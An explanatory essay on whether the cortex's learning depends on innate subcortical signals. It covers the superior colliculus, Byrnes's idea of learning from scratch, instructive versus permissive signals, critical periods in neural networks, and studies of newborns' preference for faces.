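# Innate subcortical signals and whether cortical learning needs them to become capable

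## The cortex, the structures below it, and the idea of learning from scratch

The cerebral cortex is the layered outer sheet of the mammalian brain. In adults it handles most of perception, planning and language, drawing heavily on what the person has learned. Newborn monkeys and humans have had almost no chance to learn by sight, yet they prefer to look at face-like patterns. Arcaro and Livingstone (2024), in *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology*, point out that newborn macaques nonetheless lack the patches of cortex that respond selectively to faces in older animals. If the cortex has not yet learned what a face is, some other part of the brain must be turning the eyes towards faces, which also determines which images the cortex receives and can learn from.

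The innate signals that cortical learning might need are usually thought to be subcortical, meaning that they come from below the cortex. A mechanism is innate if development builds it without experience of the thing it responds to. For example, a mouse that flees the first hawk it ever sees relies on an innate mechanism. Development can also build circuits inside the cortex, so an innate mechanism need not be subcortical. How many circuits it builds there matters a good deal to the question of whether cortical learning needs innate subcortical signals.

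### Two routes from the eye

The brainstem joins the brain to the spinal cord and contains circuits for breathing, swallowing, and moving the eyes and head. The superior colliculi are two bumps on the roof of the midbrain, the uppermost part of the brainstem (most authors use the singular, "the superior colliculus"). Each bump receives signals directly from the opposite eye. *Seeing without a Scene* explains that the equivalent structure in a frog turns the animal towards a small moving object, which is probably food, and away from a large one, which is probably a predator. *The Superior Colliculus* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2022) describes seven or eight layers in mammals and their relatives. The upper layers hold a map of the visual field. The lower layers receive touch and sound as well as vision, and help to start movements, especially saccades, the fast jumps that bring the eyes onto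 a new target.

The hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain, regulates bodily needs such as hunger and takes part in social behaviour. As an example, an essay in the magazine Asterisk describes a circuit that Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard identified in mice. When the animal is isolated, the circuit produces an aversive state, something like loneliness, that drives it to seek company. The thalamus sits near the centre of the brain and relays most sensory signals to the cortex. It consists of many clusters of neurons, called nuclei. The largest visual nucleus in primates is the pulvinar.

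A visual signal starts in the retina, where light sets off activity in the ganglion cells. The long fibres of these cells make up the optic nerve, and many of them end in the lateral geniculate nucleus, a relay in the thalamus. Neurons there pass the signal to the primary visual cortex at the back of the head. The signal then travels through further visual areas to the underside of the temporal lobe, where adults have regions that respond to faces, places and written words.

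Other fibres from the retina run to the superior colliculus, and anatomists have found them in human embryos and fetuses. Signals can pass from the upper layers of the colliculus down to the layers that control eye movements, and also up to the pulvinar, which has its own connections with the cortex.

This second route can shape cortical learning even if none of its signals reach the cortex. When the colliculus moves the eyes, a different part of the scene falls on the centre of the retina, and the first route then delivers that part to the cortex. The cortex also influences the colliculus. In macaques, all the early visual areas of the cortex send fibres to the upper colliculus, so an adult's gaze partly reflects what the cortex has learned. A newborn's cortex has learned less, yet newborns control their eye movements better than their other movements. *Modeling the Minimal Newborn's Intersubjective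 Mind* cites the argument that the colliculus supports these eye movements.

Much of the detailed work on these circuits uses mice, which are a poor model for human infants here. According to *The Mouse Superior Colliculus*, 85 to 90 per cent of a mouse's retinal ganglion cells project to the colliculus, against about 10 per cent in primates. Liu and colleagues report that particular cells in the mouse colliculus respond best to particular kinds of stimulus, which suits them to triggering an immediate defence. In primates, most cells in the upper layers of the colliculus respond to whatever appears in their part of the visual field, regardless of its shape or direction of movement. Such cells are good for marking where something new has appeared, but it is less clear how they could tell a face from any other object.

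### What counts as learning from scratch

The claim that the cortex starts almost empty needs a precise form, because taken literally it is false: the cortex has layers, areas and long-distance wiring well before birth. Steven Byrnes, in *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, a post that he last revised in January 2026, supplies one. Byrnes is a physicist who moved into AI safety research. A part of the brain learns from scratch, on his definition, if its outputs at first help the animal no more often than chance would, and become useful only through learning within the animal's own lifetime. He allows such a system four kinds of innate ingredient:

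- learning rules, which determine how connections change and under what conditions;
- inference rules, which determine what output the system produces now, given its inputs and whatever it has learned so far;
- an architecture, meaning the large-scale wiring between the system's parts and to its inputs and outputs;
- settings such as the speed of learning, which may differ between regions, shift during development, or change from moment to moment under chemical signals from elsewhere in the brain.

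The definition rules out useful initial content, meaning connections already set so that the output is useful to the animal before any learning. Byrnes's analogy for learning from scratch is an artificial neural network whose connection strengths start at random values. A designer can still build in a lot of structure within this definition. For example, a convolutional network, a common type for recognising images, is wired to favour patterns among neighbouring pixels and to treat a pattern the same way wherever it appears in the picture. With random connection strengths, it labels photographs no better than chance until it is trained. Byrnes would also count a cortex with 50,000 different learning rules in 50,000 places as learning from scratch, although he does not believe the real cortex is like that.

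A learned behaviour can be as reliable as an instinct. Byrnes imagines a bird whose brainstem contains an innate circuit for rating songs but no recipe for singing one. A second system, learning from scratch, could use those ratings to find the recipe by trial and error, and every bird of the species would end up with a proper song. However, not every lasting change in the brain is learning from scratch. A circuit in the mouse hypothalamus makes the animal more aggressive the more fights it wins. Byrnes compares this to a counter, because the behaviour is innate and experience adjusts one number in it.

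The definition of learning from scratch is imprecise. One commenter on the post pointed out that a learning rule could itself contain innate content, since its first step might set every connection to its adult value. The same commenter asked whether a brain's starting state occurs at the first synapse, at birth or when the eyes open. Growth and refinement overlap, so any answer looks arbitrary. Byrnes grants that learning may begin in the womb, where a fetus already has sounds, its own movements and perhaps spontaneous activity in the retina to learn from. He responded to the broader concern about the definition by asking whether code that did the same useful computations as the cortex, for the same reasons, could be a learning-from-scratch algorithm. This version of the claim is clearer, but nobody can test it yet.

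### The Learning Subsystem and the Steering Subsystem

Byrnes divides the whole brain by this criterion. His Learning Subsystem consists of the cortex, the cerebellum and the striatum (a large structure beneath the cortex involved in choosing actions), which together make up more than 90 per cent of the human brain by volume. His Steering Subsystem is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. He leaves the thalamus partly outside the scheme, because much of it works as part of the cortex's learning machinery while some of it does other things. "Subcortical" therefore does not mean the same as "Steering", since the striatum is subcortical but, on Byrnes's account, learns from scratch.

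The Steering Subsystem has two jobs. It runs the reactions an animal needs before it has had time to learn, and it sends the Learning Subsystem rewards and other signals that determine what the animal learns. The Asterisk essay uses this second job to explain why people learn social deception and squirrels learn to bury nuts, even though the learning parts of their brains have much the same structure.

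Byrnes draws the line where he does for several reasons. He cites Blumberg and Adolph, who argued in 2023 that the cortex does not control movements of the eyes, face, head or limbs at birth and gains that control slowly over the first year and beyond. He also notes that the cortical areas that handle vision, speech and planning in adults look like variations on one design, which makes sense if one learning procedure receives different inputs and training signals in different places. Finally, he points to layers of tiny, numerous neurons that seem to mix their inputs at random on a fine scale, because later stages can use a random mixture only by learning how. This argument is more convincing for the cerebellum, which has about 50 billion such cells, than for the cortex. The commenter quoted above replied that the corresponding connections in the cortex follow orderly patterns.

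Byrnes says, though, that his confidence comes mainly from how well the assumption has helped him explain other facts about the brain, which an outsider cannot easily check. The Asterisk essay is sympathetic but calls the theory "far from validated in its details". As evidence for the theory, it cites a 2023 survey of the mouse brain by Fei Chen and colleagues, who found a disproportionate share of distinct cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. That fits a Steering Subsystem full of special-purpose circuits, but regions that manage breathing, feeding and fleeing would presumably need many cell types whether or not they also trained the cortex.

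### Why an innate reaction needs its own sensory processor

On Byrnes's account, the brain needs to process vision twice, once in the visual cortex and once in the superior colliculus. In the earlier example of the mouse and the hawk, the mouse has a brainstem circuit that detects an approaching bird and connects directly to a circuit for running away. To build this reaction, development must link neurons that respond to a dark, expanding shape overhead with neurons that start the escape. The visual cortex may well come to contain neurons of the first kind, but which ones they are depends on random starting values and on what that mouse sees. The genome therefore cannot specify a connection from them to anything, so development needs a second detector, made of cells whose responses it fixes itself.

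If the brainstem is to send the cortex a training signal, such as a reward whenever a face comes into view, it must have some crude test for faces that works before the cortex has learned the concept. The Asterisk essay describes the superior colliculus as a mostly innate visual system that detects motion, faces and threats. Motion and threats are easy to believe, but faces are harder to reconcile with what Liu and colleagues report about the primate colliculus. Even in mice, *A projection specific logic to sampling visual inputs in mouse superior colliculus* treats it as an open question how far fixed rules link the inputs of collicular circuits to their targets.

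The argument also depends on the premise that development does not fix what cortical neurons respond to. If it did fix this for certain neurons, it could wire an innate reaction directly from them, and the case for a separate processor would be much weaker.

### How empty the newborn cortex is

Many researchers reject the premise. Byrnes names the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker, whose tradition holds that evolution built specialised modules into the mind. The objections from neuroscience are narrower and easier to test.

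Arcaro and Livingstone (2017), in *A hierarchical, retinotopic proto-organization of the primate visual system at birth*, scanned the brains of two macaques aged 10 and 18 days. Film clips of faces and scenes produced hardly any measurable response in the cortex, so the researchers looked instead at which regions rose and fell in activity together while the animals rested. Each of 16 visual areas matched its counterpart in the opposite hemisphere more closely than it matched other areas. The areas fell into the two broad processing streams seen in adults, and the activity followed the layout of the visual field, with neighbouring points in space represented at neighbouring points on the cortex. Face-selective clusters appeared only months later. The study had only two animals, and even the younger one had already had ten days of visual experience. Still, nobody seriously doubts that the cortex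 has maps of this kind very early.

Byrnes can accept a map of visual space because it is architecture. A bias toward certain shapes is a harder case. Before the macaques had any face regions, the part of their visual cortex that handles the centre of gaze already favoured curved shapes over straight ones. This looks somewhat like content, since faces are curved and monkeys look at them directly. Arcaro and Livingstone argue in their later review that the bias follows from the map itself, because neurons that cover small patches of the visual field respond best to short, bent contours. They also note that face regions form in consistent places from one macaque to the next, so development does fix their approximate location. That location would not help to wire up a newborn's reaction to faces, because the neurons there do not yet respond selectively to faces.

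Human infants show a similar early order. Kubota, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *White matter connections of human ventral temporal cortex are organized by cytoarchitecture*, used a form of MRI that traces nerve fibres to compare 42 infants with 21 adults. The youngest group averaged about four weeks old. In the infants, the wiring of the high-level visual regions already varied systematically with tissue type, position in the visual field and, less cleanly, the category each region prefers in adults. The study again measured wiring, not what the neurons respond to.

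In *Infants have rich visual categories in ventrotemporal cortex at 2 months*, O’Doherty, Dineen and colleagues (2026) measured brain responses in awake infants as they looked at pictures from 12 categories in a scanner. In 101 two-month-olds, they found activity patterns in high-level visual cortex that grouped the pictures by category. This is the strongest evidence that a very young human cortex holds something like knowledge, but it can't show that the knowledge is innate, because the infants had already had two months of visual experience. An artificial network that had learned from images grouped the pictures in a similar way, so the infants could have learned the same features from what they saw. The researchers also left out faces, on the grounds that humans probably have specialised mechanisms for them.

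The newborn cortex has plenty of innate order, and most of it looks like layout. Whether any of it is useful content is still disputed, and Byrnes himself expects minor exceptions to learning from scratch.

Does a cortex that learns in this way need innate signals, from subcortical structures or from within the cortex itself, to become capable, or do these signals only make its learning faster and more reliable? Would anyone who copied the cortex's learning method to build an artificial general intelligence also have to understand these signals?

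## What it means for cortical learning to need an innate signal

Whether the cortex needs innate signals depends on what it could learn without them. A newborn's habit of looking at faces might be the only thing that makes later face recognition possible, or it might just let the cortex learn to recognize faces a few weeks sooner. People could call either a need, but only the first would be a serious problem for someone trying to build a copy of the cortex.

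### Five kinds of help

An innate signal can help a learner in at least five ways:

- It can choose the learner's data. If a midbrain circuit turns the eyes to faces, the cortex receives more pictures of faces, although nothing marks them as important.
- It can supply a teaching signal, which is an internally produced label or reward. A reward for seeing a face, for example, adds something that the picture itself does not contain.
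- It can gate plasticity, the capacity of connections between neurons to change. A chemical that the brainstem releases at a sudden noise might let connections change for the next few seconds, whatever the animal happens to be looking at.
- It can set the timing of learning over months or years, by opening and closing a sensitive period in which experience has unusually strong effects. People who first hear a language in early childhood usually end up sounding like native speakers and adult learners seldom do, and an innate timetable is one possible reason.
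- It can lay down initial maps. Before an animal can see, bursts of activity sweep across its retina. Neighbouring cells fire together, so later stages of the visual system can connect neighbours to neighbours.

One circuit may help in several of these ways at once, but evidence that it helps in one way is not evidence that it helps in the others. For example, a newborn turning towards faces shows that something is selecting the data it learns from, but not that its cortex receives a reward.

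### Instructive and permissive signals

Developmental biologists faced a similar problem in embryos, where one tissue often causes its neighbour to develop in a particular way. Gilbert (2000) explains in *Induction and Competence* that the part of the embryo that will become the retina makes the tissue over it form a lens. When biologists moved the future retina beneath a different part of the head, a lens formed there instead. In 1968, Howard Holtzer called this kind of interaction instructive, because the responding tissue could not have developed that way without the signal. In a permissive interaction, the responding tissue already has everything it needs except a suitable environment. For example, many tissues develop only on a surface containing the protein fibronectin, which has no influence on what kind of cell they become.

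Removing a signal does not show whether it was instructive or merely permissive, since development can fail in either case. Norman Wessells therefore proposed in 1977 that most instructive interactions meet three conditions. Tissue B develops in a certain way when tissue A is present, fails to do so when A is absent, and still fails when another tissue, C, replaces A. These conditions are useful but not decisive, because a door key would meet all three and yet contains no information about the room behind the door. The "organizer", a region of the early embryo that sets off the formation of the whole body plan, is a similar case. Calcott, in *Further Clarification on Permissive and Instructive Causes*, recounts that biologists at first expected its signal to be full of instructions, but it turned out to be a simple switch, and the instructions were elsewhere, mostly in the DNA of the responding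 cells.

Philosophers have tried to put a number on the difference. One proposal, which Calcott helped to develop, measures how much control a cause gives over its effect:

I(Ĉ; E) = H(E) − H(E | Ĉ)

Here H is uncertainty in bits, E is the effect, and the hat on C means that an experimenter sets the cause instead of observing it. A radio's on-off switch has two positions, so it can give at most 1 bit of control over what comes out. A dial with 64 stations can give up to 6 bits. Another philosopher, Bourrat, defends a version of the view that permissive causes are the ones with low scores. Calcott disagrees, because biologists use the distinction to explain how a simple switch can produce a complicated result, and a low score for the switch does not explain that. He concedes that biologists use the terms loosely.

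*Spatiotemporal Features of Retinal Waves Instruct the Wiring of the Visual Circuitry* (Arroyo and Feller, 2016) gives a more practical way to distinguish permissive from instructive neural activity. Activity is permissive if some other process does the organising and requires only a minimum amount of firing. It is instructive if the pattern of firing contains information about the resulting map. The two are hard to tell apart in experiments because most ways of disturbing the pattern also change the amount of firing.

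The same chemical could play either role in the cortex, so identifying it would not settle which role it plays. If it makes connections plastic once, at birth, it is permissive under any of these definitions. If it arrives only when a face is in view, its timing carries information about faces, and the cortex could use it as a teaching signal.

### Four claims about need

The claim that cortical learning needs an innate signal could mean that the cortex never becomes capable of much without it. This claim would matter most to someone copying the cortex. A narrower claim is that the cortex needs the signal for one skill, so a child without it would learn to walk and read but never become good at recognising faces. Or the signal might only speed up learning, in which case the child would still become good at recognising faces, but later.

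The remaining possibility is that the signal determines what the cortex learns about, or what the animal comes to value, but has no effect on how capable the animal becomes. A squirrel's drive to bury nuts may be a signal of this kind. This claim is separate from the others rather than a weaker form of them, because a signal could have no effect on intelligence and still determine all the goals that intelligence serves.

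Whether each of the four claims is true depends on the circumstances. For example, a pull towards faces might be essential for a baby who sees few of them but superfluous for one whose relatives hold it face to face all day. In *Causation in Biology*, Woodward (2009) uses "stability" for whether a causal relationship continues to hold when background conditions change.

"Innate" is often confused with "subcortical". The bursts of activity in the retina are innate, but they start in the eye, so showing that the cortex needs an innate signal does not show that the signal comes from the brainstem.

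The other confusion is between needing a signal and needing the particular circuit that normally provides it. For example, the superior colliculus and the frontal eye field, a region of the frontal cortex, both connect to the circuits that move the eyes. *Methods matter*, a primer on techniques for disabling parts of animal brains, reports that an animal that permanently loses one of the two has only temporary trouble making saccades, while an animal that loses both has lasting trouble. The animal needs a command to move its eyes, but either region can provide it.

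### When an accelerator becomes a necessity

An example with invented figures shows how a signal that only speeds learning can turn into one that the learner can't do without. Suppose that a learner needs N = 10,000 useful views of faces before it can recognise people reliably. It gets r = 600 views an hour, and a share p of them is useful. It collects rp useful views an hour, so the time it needs is

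T = N / (r p)

If its eyes wander and 2% of its views are useful, it collects 12 useful views an hour and needs about 833 hours, or about three and a half months at eight hours of looking a day. If an innate signal raises the share to 25%, it collects 150 an hour and needs about 67 hours, or a little over a week.

So far the signal only speeds up learning. Now suppose that learning stops when a sensitive period closes after D hours. The learner then succeeds only if p is at least N/(rD), which is 3.3% when D = 500. The unguided learner has 6,000 useful views by that point and never recognises people reliably, while the guided one finished long before. Both would succeed with D = 1,000 and both would fail with D = 50, so the signal is necessary only if the period closes between 67 and 833 hours.

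An engineer can change every term in the formula. If the engineer removes the deadline, the unguided learner finishes after 833 hours. If the engineer curates the data so that every view is useful, learning takes about 17 hours. Showing the learner 60,000 views an hour would cut the time to about 8 hours, even if only 2% of them were useful. So a child might need the signal even if a machine with the same learning method does not.

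The formula treats p as fixed, although a learner that already knows a little about faces might start to look for them, which would shorten the unguided time. It also assumes that useless views do no harm. Removing the deadline may be difficult too, because a learner can have one that nobody built in. *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Neural Networks* (2017) describes image-recognition networks that received pictures with a cataract-like defect early in training. If the defect lasted too long, no amount of later training on normal pictures restored full accuracy. *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) found similar effects in networks simple enough to analyse mathematically, and traced them mainly to the depth of the network and the distribution of its data.

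Poor early data seems to do less lasting harm to language models than to people. *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models* (2024) reports that the models remain far more plastic late in training than human learners do. Engineers can also discard a damaged network and train a new one on better data.

### Three thought experiments

Suppose machines keep a cortex alive and awake without a brainstem, and a perfect curator feeds it exactly the pictures and sounds from which it can learn most. If it learns to recognise faces, it didn't need the brainstem for that skill, but it may still have needed the curator's knowledge of what to show it. Choosing recordings isn't enough to teach it to reach for a cup, because it must act and see the result, so the right next picture depends on what it has just done. The curator also supplies no rewards, so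 the cortex might come to predict the world very well and still have no reason to prefer one outcome to another. Whether it would then count as "capable" depends on whether the word means knowing things or getting them done.

In the next case, the brainstem keeps its other functions, but a crude classifier replaces its guidance and turns the eyes towards anything with two dark patches above a third. If the classifier accepts 80% of faces and 5% of everything else (again, invented figures), then among 1,000 things in the surroundings, 20 of them faces, it accepts 16 faces and 49 other things. About 25% of what the cortex now looks at is a face. Even this very poor detector is enough to produce the whole improvement from 833 hours to 67. The cortex would need guidance towards roughly the right category, and anyone copying it would need to know that category, but not how evolution wired the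 detector.

This works only if checking a candidate takes much less time than looking at it. To supply the cortex with 600 views an hour, the classifier must check about 9,200 candidates an hour at the edge of vision. If the eyes had to land on each candidate first, the classifier would be useless. Its errors would also matter more if it gave rewards. Three quarters of the views it accepts are not of faces. Each of these wastes a few seconds of the cortex's time, but if each also brought a reward, the cortex might learn to value the wrong things.

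Finally, suppose that the brainstem works perfectly but pulls attention to ceiling lights, so that only 0.1% of views contain a useful face. Learning to recognise people would take almost 17,000 hours, twenty times as long as with no guidance. The cortex's other abilities would be more informative than this delay. If it becomes as good at recognising lamps as other cortices are at recognising faces, and is otherwise normal, the signal determines what the cortex learns and has little to do with general ability. If it becomes bad at nearly everything, because there is so little to learn from a lamp, general ability depends on some guidance towards rich data, though not necessarily towards faces. Comparing an animal that has the signal with one that lacks it would not reveal this difference.

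### What each kind of experiment can show

A lesion, meaning permanent damage to a circuit, seems the most direct test of need, but what it shows depends on when it occurs. Innate signals may act as scaffolding that the cortex no longer needs once it has learned, so if an adult loses the circuit and carries on as before, it may still have needed that circuit in infancy. An early lesion that leaves a lasting deficit is better evidence of need, but it does not show what kind of help the circuit provided. The damage may also have spread. *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits with reversible neural activity* points out that a permanent lesion in one area can cause other areas to malfunction or degenerate. If the animal recovers, either the circuit was never directly involved or another one has taken over.

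Switching a circuit off temporarily leaves less time for another to take over, but it can make a circuit look necessary when it isn't. Scientific American's *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior* describes how Bence Ölveczky used a drug to silence part of the motor cortex in rats that had learned to press a lever, and they could no longer do it. He then destroyed the same area in one rat, and ten days later, with no practice in between, the rat pressed the lever correctly. It apparently did not need the area for this skill, and the sudden silence had probably disrupted another region that it did need.

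Sensory deprivation removes the experience and leaves the innate signal in place. If an animal that has never seen a face later fails to recognise faces, it needed the experience, but it may or may not also have needed an innate signal to direct it to faces. Deprivation is better at showing that a behaviour is innate, because whatever survives cannot have come from the missing experience. In Harvard MCB's *Innate or Earned?*, the neuroscientist Dániel Barabási describes an extreme case in which zebrafish larvae grew up under an anaesthetic that blocked all brain activity, and could still perform visually guided behaviours almost normally once it had washed out. That is impressive evidence about what development can build in a fish, but we can infer little from it about what a mammal's cortex needs in order to learn things that development did not build.

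The best way to test whether cortical learning needs a signal's natural source, or only the signal, is to substitute an artificial signal. If learning still succeeds, the animal did not need the natural circuit. An experimenter can also vary the pattern of activity while keeping the amount the same, which distinguishes instructive from permissive effects. Arroyo and Feller discuss work of this kind on mice, in which stimulating both retinas together disturbed the separation of the two eyes' connections, but stimulating them at different times did not. Success with a substitute shows that the artificial signal can produce the result, though the developing brain may produce it in another way.

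Simulation takes substitution further by replacing the entire learner. *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models* (2022) describes the usual inference that if a network learns some feature of language from text alone, this is evidence that no other mechanism, such as innate grammar, is necessary for learning it. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) distinguishes two claims that this evidence might bear on. A successful network is strong evidence against the claim that no learner could acquire grammar from data without innate help. It is much weaker evidence against the claim that a child could not do so from what a child actually hears, since children learn through interaction and their circumstances differ from the network's in many other ways.

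A network's failure is even weaker evidence, because the network may lack something unrelated to innate signals. In *Investigating Critical Period Effects*, for example, language models did not lose plasticity as people do. The paper treats this as strong evidence that experience alone does not inevitably produce a critical period, but only weak evidence that humans need an innate mechanism to produce one.

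Even when a network succeeds without an innate signal, the result can be misleading if the training data already provide the help that signal would have given. Most networks learn from photographs and text that people made, and people point their cameras at what interests them. A network that learns about faces from such photographs has no brainstem, but it benefits from the photographers' brainstems, which influenced what they chose to photograph.

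## Newborns' preference for faces and the circuit behind it

Babies show an interest in faces within minutes of birth. Psychologists have measured this preference since the 1970s, and most now accept that it is real, but they still disagree about whether newborns look for faces specifically or for any pattern with more detail at the top. More recently, neuroscientists have disagreed about which circuit turns the eyes towards a face and whether that circuit could work without the cortex.

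### Babies in their first hour

Goren, Sarty and Wu (1975), in *Visual following and pattern discrimination of face-like stimuli by newborn infants*, moved simple pictures past 40 newborns who had a median age of nine minutes and had not yet seen a real face. The babies turned their eyes and heads further to follow a drawn face than to follow either of two scrambled faces or a blank outline. Psychologists largely ignored this result for more than a decade. Other studies had found no preference for faces in one-month-olds, and it was hard to see why babies would be born with a preference and then lose it.

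Johnson, Dziurawiec and colleagues (1991) repeated the experiment in *Newborns' preferential tracking of face-like stimuli and its subsequent decline*, and Morton and Johnson (1991) describe the procedure in *CONSPEC and CONLERN*. The 24 babies were 37 minutes old on average. Each lay on its back on the experimenter's lap, beneath a large protractor. The experimenter shuffled three white, head-shaped pictures: one with the features of a face in black, one with the features scrambled, and one blank. She held each picture with its unmarked back towards her so that she didn't know which one the baby was seeing. Once the baby looked at it, she moved it slowly to one side. Two observers who did not know the study's purpose later measured from videotape how far the baby had followed it.

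On average, the babies' eyes followed the face through 48 degrees, the scrambled face through 40 and the blank through 21. The differences were statistically significant, and head turns showed the same order. Adding scrambled features to a blank head increased tracking by 19 degrees, and arranging them as a face added only another 8, so most of the increase was a response to pattern of any kind. These figures don't show how much more time a baby spends looking at faces because of the preference, which is what would matter to its cortex.

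Other attempts to replicate the finding had mixed results. In 1983, Maurer and Young found that newborns' eyes followed a face further than a severely scrambled one, but not further than a moderately scrambled one, and found no difference in head turning. Morton and Johnson reply that the moderately scrambled picture still had an eye and an eyebrow on each side, so a crude face detector might have responded to it. Easterbrook and colleagues failed to find the preference in 1999. In one of their experiments, newborns followed a pair of eyes as far as they followed a whole face.

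The preference also appears with still pictures. Umilta, Simion and Valenza (1996), in *Newborn's Preference for Faces*, showed 20 newborns, aged one to about six days, two head outlines side by side, each containing three black squares. In one, the squares were where the eyes and mouth would be, and in the other, the same arrangement was upside down. The babies looked at the face-like pattern for 55.6 seconds on average and at the inverted one for 32.8.

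### Conspec and Conlern

Morton and Johnson wanted to know why the preference seemed to vanish at one month. They describe a study from their own group that used a different method. Each picture stayed on a screen until the baby looked away, and the researchers compared how long babies looked at a face, at three blobs in the positions of the eyes and mouth, and at two kinds of jumbled face. Fourteen babies of about five weeks looked at all four for about the same time. Fifteen babies of about ten weeks looked longer at the face than at any other picture, including the three blobs. At 19 weeks, 12 of 15 babies looked at the face less than at any other picture. These older babies presumably still recognized a face, but babies sometimes look longer at what is new to them, so looking time is not a simple measure of what they know.

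Morton and Johnson considered three explanations for the gap at one month. A single mechanism might fade after birth and then recover. It might instead never fade, and following a moving picture might simply be a more sensitive test than looking at a still one. Or newborns and older babies might use different mechanisms. To decide between these, the researchers tested following in older babies, seating each one in a slowly rotating chair so it had to turn its head and eyes to keep a picture in view. If there were only one mechanism, two-month-olds should have followed faces further than other patterns, because by that age they prefer faces in looking tests. Instead, the preference in following declined during the second month.

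This led to the two-process theory. Its two mechanisms are Conspec, named after "conspecific" (a member of the same species), and Conlern, which learns what conspecifics look like. The theory works as follows:

1. At birth, Conspec contains a crude specification of a face, which is three high-contrast blobs in a triangle on something about the size of a head. It has no information about any particular person.
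2. When something that fits this specification comes into view, Conspec turns the baby's eyes and head towards it. Morton and Johnson place this mechanism below the cortex, mainly in the superior colliculus.
3. Because the baby keeps turning towards faces, its developing cortex receives many images of them. Conlern, which is a set of cortical circuits, learns from these images.
4. At about two months, Conlern begins to influence where the baby looks, while Conspec's influence on following has declined.

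On this theory, the dip at one month falls between the decline of one mechanism and the rise of the other. Conspec also provides only one of the five kinds of help that an innate signal could give, which is choosing the data. Johnson, Senju and Tomalski (2014) write in *The two-process theory of face processing* that Conspec could be said to "tutor" Conlern, but it does so only by selecting Conlern's input. They took the idea from work on chicks, in which one system orients the bird towards its mother and another learns what she looks like.

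Later studies have supported a change of mechanism. In *Face Perception During Early Infancy* (1999), Mondloch and colleagues gave newborns, six-week-olds and twelve-week-olds the same test, which made the ages easier to compare. The newborns' preferences depended on both how visible a pattern was and how much it resembled a face. The preferences changed at six and twelve weeks, which the researchers attributed to a growing influence of the cortex. Umilta and colleagues found the newborn preference with still pictures, so it does not depend on following a moving target.

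The original theory's timetable is probably too slow, though. Reynolds and Roth (2018), in *The Development of Attentional Biases for Faces in Infancy*, describe babies about 45 hours old who preferred their mother's face to a stranger's after an average of only four hours with her. Conspec cannot tell one person from another, so something else in these babies had already learned to recognize her face. In another study they review, regions towards the back of the temporal cortex responded more to moving faces than to arms or objects in babies one to five days old, and this response was larger in babies who were more hours old. They also mention findings that newborns prefer attractive faces and faces with a direct gaze. Johnson and colleagues argue that a detector working from a blurred image could explain both preferences. Such a detector would not explain the preference for the mother's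 face, and the two mechanisms now seem likely to overlap from the first days of life.

### Faces or top-heavy patterns

Some psychologists doubted that newborns had any information about faces. Newborns see only coarse detail, and they might prefer faces just because the sizes and contrasts of the features are easy for them to see. Umilta and colleagues tested this "sensory" explanation by making the squares in one pattern more visible, using stripes of about the width that newborns see best. When both patterns were upside down, 11 newborns looked at the striped squares for 54.1 seconds and the plain black ones for 23.4. The researchers then showed an upright pattern with plain squares alongside an inverted pattern with striped squares. If only visibility mattered, newborns should have looked longer at the striped squares again. Instead, 15 newborns looked at the upright, face-like pattern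 for 79.5 seconds and the other for 49.1.

So the arrangement matters, but the babies might have preferred the upright pattern to the upside-down one because it was top-heavy, with two eyes above one mouth. Simion, Macchi Cassia and others had found that newborns look longer at a plain square with more black shapes in its upper half than at the same square upside down, even though neither looks like a face.

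In *Newborns' Preference for Faces*, Turati, Simion and colleagues (2002) tried to separate the two explanations with three experiments on babies between one and about three and a half days old. Every pattern they showed the babies had three black squares inside a head-shaped outline.

| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Lopsided pattern with two squares at the top, against lopsided pattern with two at the bottom | Babies preferred the top-heavy pattern: 53.9 seconds against 37.6 |
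| Face-like pattern, against lopsided pattern with two squares at the top | No significant preference |
| Face-like arrangement low in the outline, against non-face arrangement high in the outline | Babies preferred the non-face arrangement |

The top row shows that newborns prefer top-heavy patterns in which the squares do not form a face. The middle row is weaker evidence than it looks, because only 15 babies took part and the study could easily have missed a small preference for the face. The bottom row is the hardest to reconcile with Conspec. A defender could answer that eyes and a mouth squeezed into the chin are a poor example of a face, so Conspec might not have responded to them.

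Simion and Di Giorgio (2015), in *Face perception and processing in early infancy*, extend the argument to photographs of real faces. When researchers rearranged the features so that more of them lay near the top, newborns preferred the rearranged face to the normal one. Simion and Di Giorgio describe a second general bias, towards "congruent" patterns, whose features match the shape around them. A triangle with its wide side at the top is congruent if most of the shapes inside it are near that side. A face is congruent because the eyes occupy the wider part of the outline and the mouth the narrower part. Newborns looked longer at congruent triangles and trapezoids than at incongruent ones.

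The best evidence against this account is that newborns' preference for the upright pattern disappeared when the contrast was reversed, with white features on a dark face. If newborns wanted only more elements at the top, reversing the contrast should have made no difference. The researchers who found this suggested that evolution has shaped newborn vision to find faces in natural light, which comes from above. Simion and Di Giorgio point out that the result is a failure to find a preference, and that reversing the contrast may make a pattern harder for a newborn to separate from its background. They ask for the same test on patterns that are not faces, which seems the right way to settle the matter.

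In 2014, Wilkinson and colleagues proposed another general explanation, that newborns look at whatever produces the best match between the images in their two eyes. A face produces a good match because its eyes are about as far apart as the baby's own. A robot programmed on this principle showed several of the newborn preferences without any stored information about faces. Reynolds and Roth consider this the best model so far, though they admit that it does not reproduce babies' preference for upright faces over inverted ones. They suggest adding a second general bias, towards the upper part of the visual field.

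The babies' ages complicate these results. Goren and colleagues tested babies who had seen no faces, but the experiments that best separate faces from top-heavy patterns used babies who were one to three days old, and four hours with its mother is enough for a baby to prefer her face. If anything, seeing faces should have made the older babies favour real faces over top-heavy imitations, so their failure to do so supports the general account. By three months, babies do prefer a real face to a scrambled face with more features at the top, which Simion and Di Giorgio attribute to visual experience.

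The dispute is unresolved, but the two accounts are more similar than they sound. Conspec's triangle of blobs is only a very rough idea of a face. The general account may also depend on the superior colliculus. Simion and Di Giorgio suggest that newborns favour top-heavy patterns because this structure plays a major part in exploring the upper visual field.

### Why a general bias could be enough

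A detector can find faces without containing a description of them if it uses a simpler test that rules out most other things near a baby. Faces have high contrast and most of their detail near the top, and they move, come close to the baby and react to what it does. Few other things in a newborn's surroundings do all of this. Simion and Di Giorgio argue that general biases are enough to bring the baby's gaze back to faces often, so that its visual system can learn about them.

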